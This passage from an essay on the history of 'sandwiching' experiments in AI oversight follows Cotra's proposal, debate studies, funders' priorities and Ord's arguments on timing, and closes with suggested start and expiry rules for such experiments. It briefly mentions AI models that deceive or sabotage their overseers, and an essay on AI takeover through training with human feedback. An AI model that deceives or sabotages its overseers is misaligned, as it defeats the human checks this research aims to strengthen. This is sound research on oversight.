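Starting from a finished assistant also makes it hard to exclude experts. Outside researchers usually cannot see who wrote and graded a commercial model's training examples, and Cotra had pointed out that companies have good reason to hire the best people for that work. The model may therefore have already been trained with expert help, which would break the rule against using experts.

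Some room for improvement remains. Burns and colleagues' simple training method did poorly when models had to predict which replies people prefer. In Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, models did far better alone than people did with them. Cotra wanted to close a gap in what a model offers, but this gap lies mostly in what people tell the model and take from its answers. Training the model to ask better questions might narrow it, and non-experts could plausibly supply the feedback.

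The reviewer of Cotra's post had blamed the low appeal of handicapping a model. This fits what researchers did instead, which was to build InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. That work used much the same skills and produced something customers wanted. The incentive has not gone away, so it could explain the whole period, but its persistence also means we can't use the dates to test whether it does.

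Funders' interests changed too. When Open Philanthropy called for technical proposals in 2021, improving human feedback was one of its four areas. Its 2025 call listed 21 areas, and none had improving human feedback as its main purpose. Open Philanthropy did want researchers to test oversight methods, including debate, against models that try to sabotage them. That may well be a better use of money, because sandwiching was never much of a test of whether people can oversee models that deceive them, as Cotra had admitted.

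The dates therefore support weak models and slow trials as explanations for the first test. For the years since, shrinking headroom and weak incentives are more plausible causes, and quicker experiments probably made both worse. A researcher who can try an idea on two language models in an afternoon needs a strong reason to spend months training one model with experts and another with the public.

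### Cotra's later view, and what companies use

In July 2022, Cotra published an essay on how training with human feedback could lead to an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether this meant a change of mind about sandwiching, Cotra replied, "I'm still fairly optimistic about sandwiching." The essay had deliberately assumed that developers would use naive methods. Cotra thought that debate, splitting a problem among many helpers, and training models to help people evaluate other models could make a significant difference if done carefully, and that sandwiching could test these methods.

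The exchange probably took place before the first results, so it is better evidence of what Cotra hoped for than of what the experiments showed. Researchers have since tested debate with human judges several times, but they have given the other two methods much less attention in studies of this kind.

AI companies do not appear to use any of these methods regularly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found some progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Undocumented use is possible, since companies publish little about how they train and check their models. But a company with a method that reliably let people supervise stronger models would have good reasons to say so.

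The finding also depends on what counts as a protocol. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic uses automatic reviews to check its AI agents' work. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, as saying that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has written. Both practices are model-assisted oversight in a loose sense. Sandwiching could help show whether people who rely on such reviews catch more errors or just feel more confident.

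The need now exists. Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the output. But Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of AI-written work to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand.

They propose that an independent auditor choose a piece of research and require the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If those people could not, development of that piece would stop until they could. The audits would require people to understand the work themselves, whereas Cotra wanted to find out how far help from models can make up for missing knowledge. A company could do both, but the audits would limit how far it could rely on supervisors who do not understand the work.

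### The case for designing early

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had considered this kind of timing in a 2014 essay on reducing existential risk. His main argument for waiting was "nearsightedness," meaning that the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what will help. Early researchers may therefore work on the wrong thing, on something others would have done anyway, or on something later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

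Other work is worth more when done early, such as choosing a better direction, acquiring skills, and attracting people and money that will multiply over time. Ord thought such work could plausibly be worth ten times as much now as later. Some research also has to start early because its many steps must happen in sequence, though Ord was less sure how much this matters. The path from human feedback in 2017 to useful AI debates in 2024 is a fair example of this sequential research.

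By this reasoning, writing a proposal early is useful, but running a full experiment early may not be. Cotra's post took little effort to write and gave other people a research direction. A large sandwiching project on GPT-J in 2021 would probably have taught researchers mostly about GPT-J's weaknesses.

The early design had some clear benefits. Ziegler turned it into criteria within five months. When Bowman and colleagues ran their test, they could say exactly which parts they had relaxed, and readers could take that into account when judging the result. Without a shared design, the differences between later studies would be much harder to see.

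Cotra had also expected benefits from learning practical details, such as how to choose and train judges, word questions for them and combine their answers. Some of these details did matter. Weighting votes by confidence improved accuracy in both Bowman and colleagues' test and Carro and colleagues' debates, although the two studies were four years apart and used very different models.

The strongest argument for planning ahead is that the opportunities to run these experiments passed quickly. In 2023, Bowman was still waiting for models good enough to debate the GPQA science questions. By September 2024, a model had outscored experts on the hardest of them. Anyone who waited for good enough models before designing an experiment would have had very little time to run it.

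Researchers following Ord's own schedule would have missed a larger opportunity. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away, partly because experts in a survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. So Ord favored general preparation in the next decade and more research on specific risks in the following decades. Within that first decade, models scored higher on MMLU than careful non-experts, and then higher than the estimate for experts. But Ord was writing about existential risk as a whole, and allowed for early research to show which problems deserved attention.

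Ord also included a counterargument from a colleague, Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when a danger will arrive, and if it arrives early, few people will have worked on it. Suppose ten people would work on a problem for five years before an early deadline, while a hundred would work on it for twenty years before a late one. One extra year of work by one person adds 2% to the total in the first case and 0.05% in the second. If extra work brings diminishing returns, it makes sense to do some of it sooner than the most likely date would suggest. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord went further and argued that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of waiting for certainty, and that this matters most for how they divide the work among themselves.

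### What an early design gets wrong

Cotra made several guesses about future models, and some became outdated. She assumed that researchers would start with a model whose main fault was imitating internet users. Within two years, they were starting with polite assistants whose main fault, for this purpose, was sounding sure of wrong answers. Cotra also concentrated on answers too difficult for a supervisor to judge. If Bodkin and colleagues are right about volume, many supervisors will face answers they could judge but have no time to read. Ziegler's restricted readers, who saw only snippets of a document, may prove more realistic than they looked in 2021.

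These mistakes did little harm, because Cotra had left much of the design open. Some readers of a draft had wanted the proposal to test a particular long-term solution, such as Paul Christiano's. Cotra declined, partly because Christiano's plan was developing so fast that it might look quite different within a year or two. The proposal instead described a test that could be applied to any method, and such a test can remain useful after the methods people had in mind when they wrote it have been replaced.

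Researchers can also apply the name of a well-known design to easier experiments. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists weak-to-strong generalization and model-written evaluations as methods that researchers have assessed with sandwiching. In model-written evaluations, a model produces material that would otherwise rely on human labels. Neither method requires a non-expert person, and Burns and colleagues had said only that their work on weak-to-strong generalization resembled sandwiching. A reader who accepted the list would think researchers knew much more about human supervisors than they do.

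Bowman had proposed replacing people with weaker models only to speed up the early stages and prepare for experiments with people. Bowman wrote that standard sandwiching would remain the priority, because any real alignment process will eventually need input from people, and researchers had little practice in collecting it. But experiments with weaker models also produce publishable results, so researchers have less reason to go on to experiments with people.

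### Rules the case supports

This history shows what the plan lacked that its authors could have supplied at the time, but one case cannot prove that a different plan would have worked better.

The clearest omission was a measurable condition for starting. Cotra thought the ambitious projects would have to wait until models were strong enough, but did not say how anyone would know when they were. Nobody could have known this for the exam questions, because nobody had measured how well careful non-experts did on them. Bowman and colleagues published that figure eleven months after Gopher had passed it. The measurement requires no AI, so researchers could have made it in 2021 and then watched for the first model to pass it.

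A usable starting condition would cover both of Cotra's requirements. With law questions, for example, researchers might begin when a model that hasn't seen solved examples beats careful non-experts by ten points, and when people who question the model reject more of its wrong answers than people who only read its answers. Checking the second part would require a short trial with each new model, but a few dozen people and a fixed set of questions might be enough to show a large effect.

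An expiry condition matters because, without one, researchers may go on grading a model against experts who know less than it does. They could recheck a sample of disagreements between the model and the answer key, and retire the task once the model is right in most of them. The physics problems of 2026 would have failed this check, since GPT-6 Astra's answers led the researchers to several errors in the specialists' solutions.

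Tasks and participants are the safest things to prepare in advance. Five of the studies with human judges between 2022 and 2024 used the short stories in QuALITY, while the advisers changed from professional writers to GPT-4-Turbo. The stories remained useful because a person with enough time can still read them and determine the correct answer. Questions that depend on rare expertise are more realistic but stop being useful sooner, so a team preparing early would want both kinds. Much of the work with participants doesn't need a finished model either, as Irving and Askell argued when they used people as debaters.

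The case also supports setting a date or condition for restoring what the first version leaves out. Bowman and colleagues listed their omissions carefully, but their wording, "as it becomes clearer which techniques show promise", did not commit anyone to act. They could have written that the next study would train a model on human judges' decisions once those judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, a condition Khan and colleagues met in 2024.
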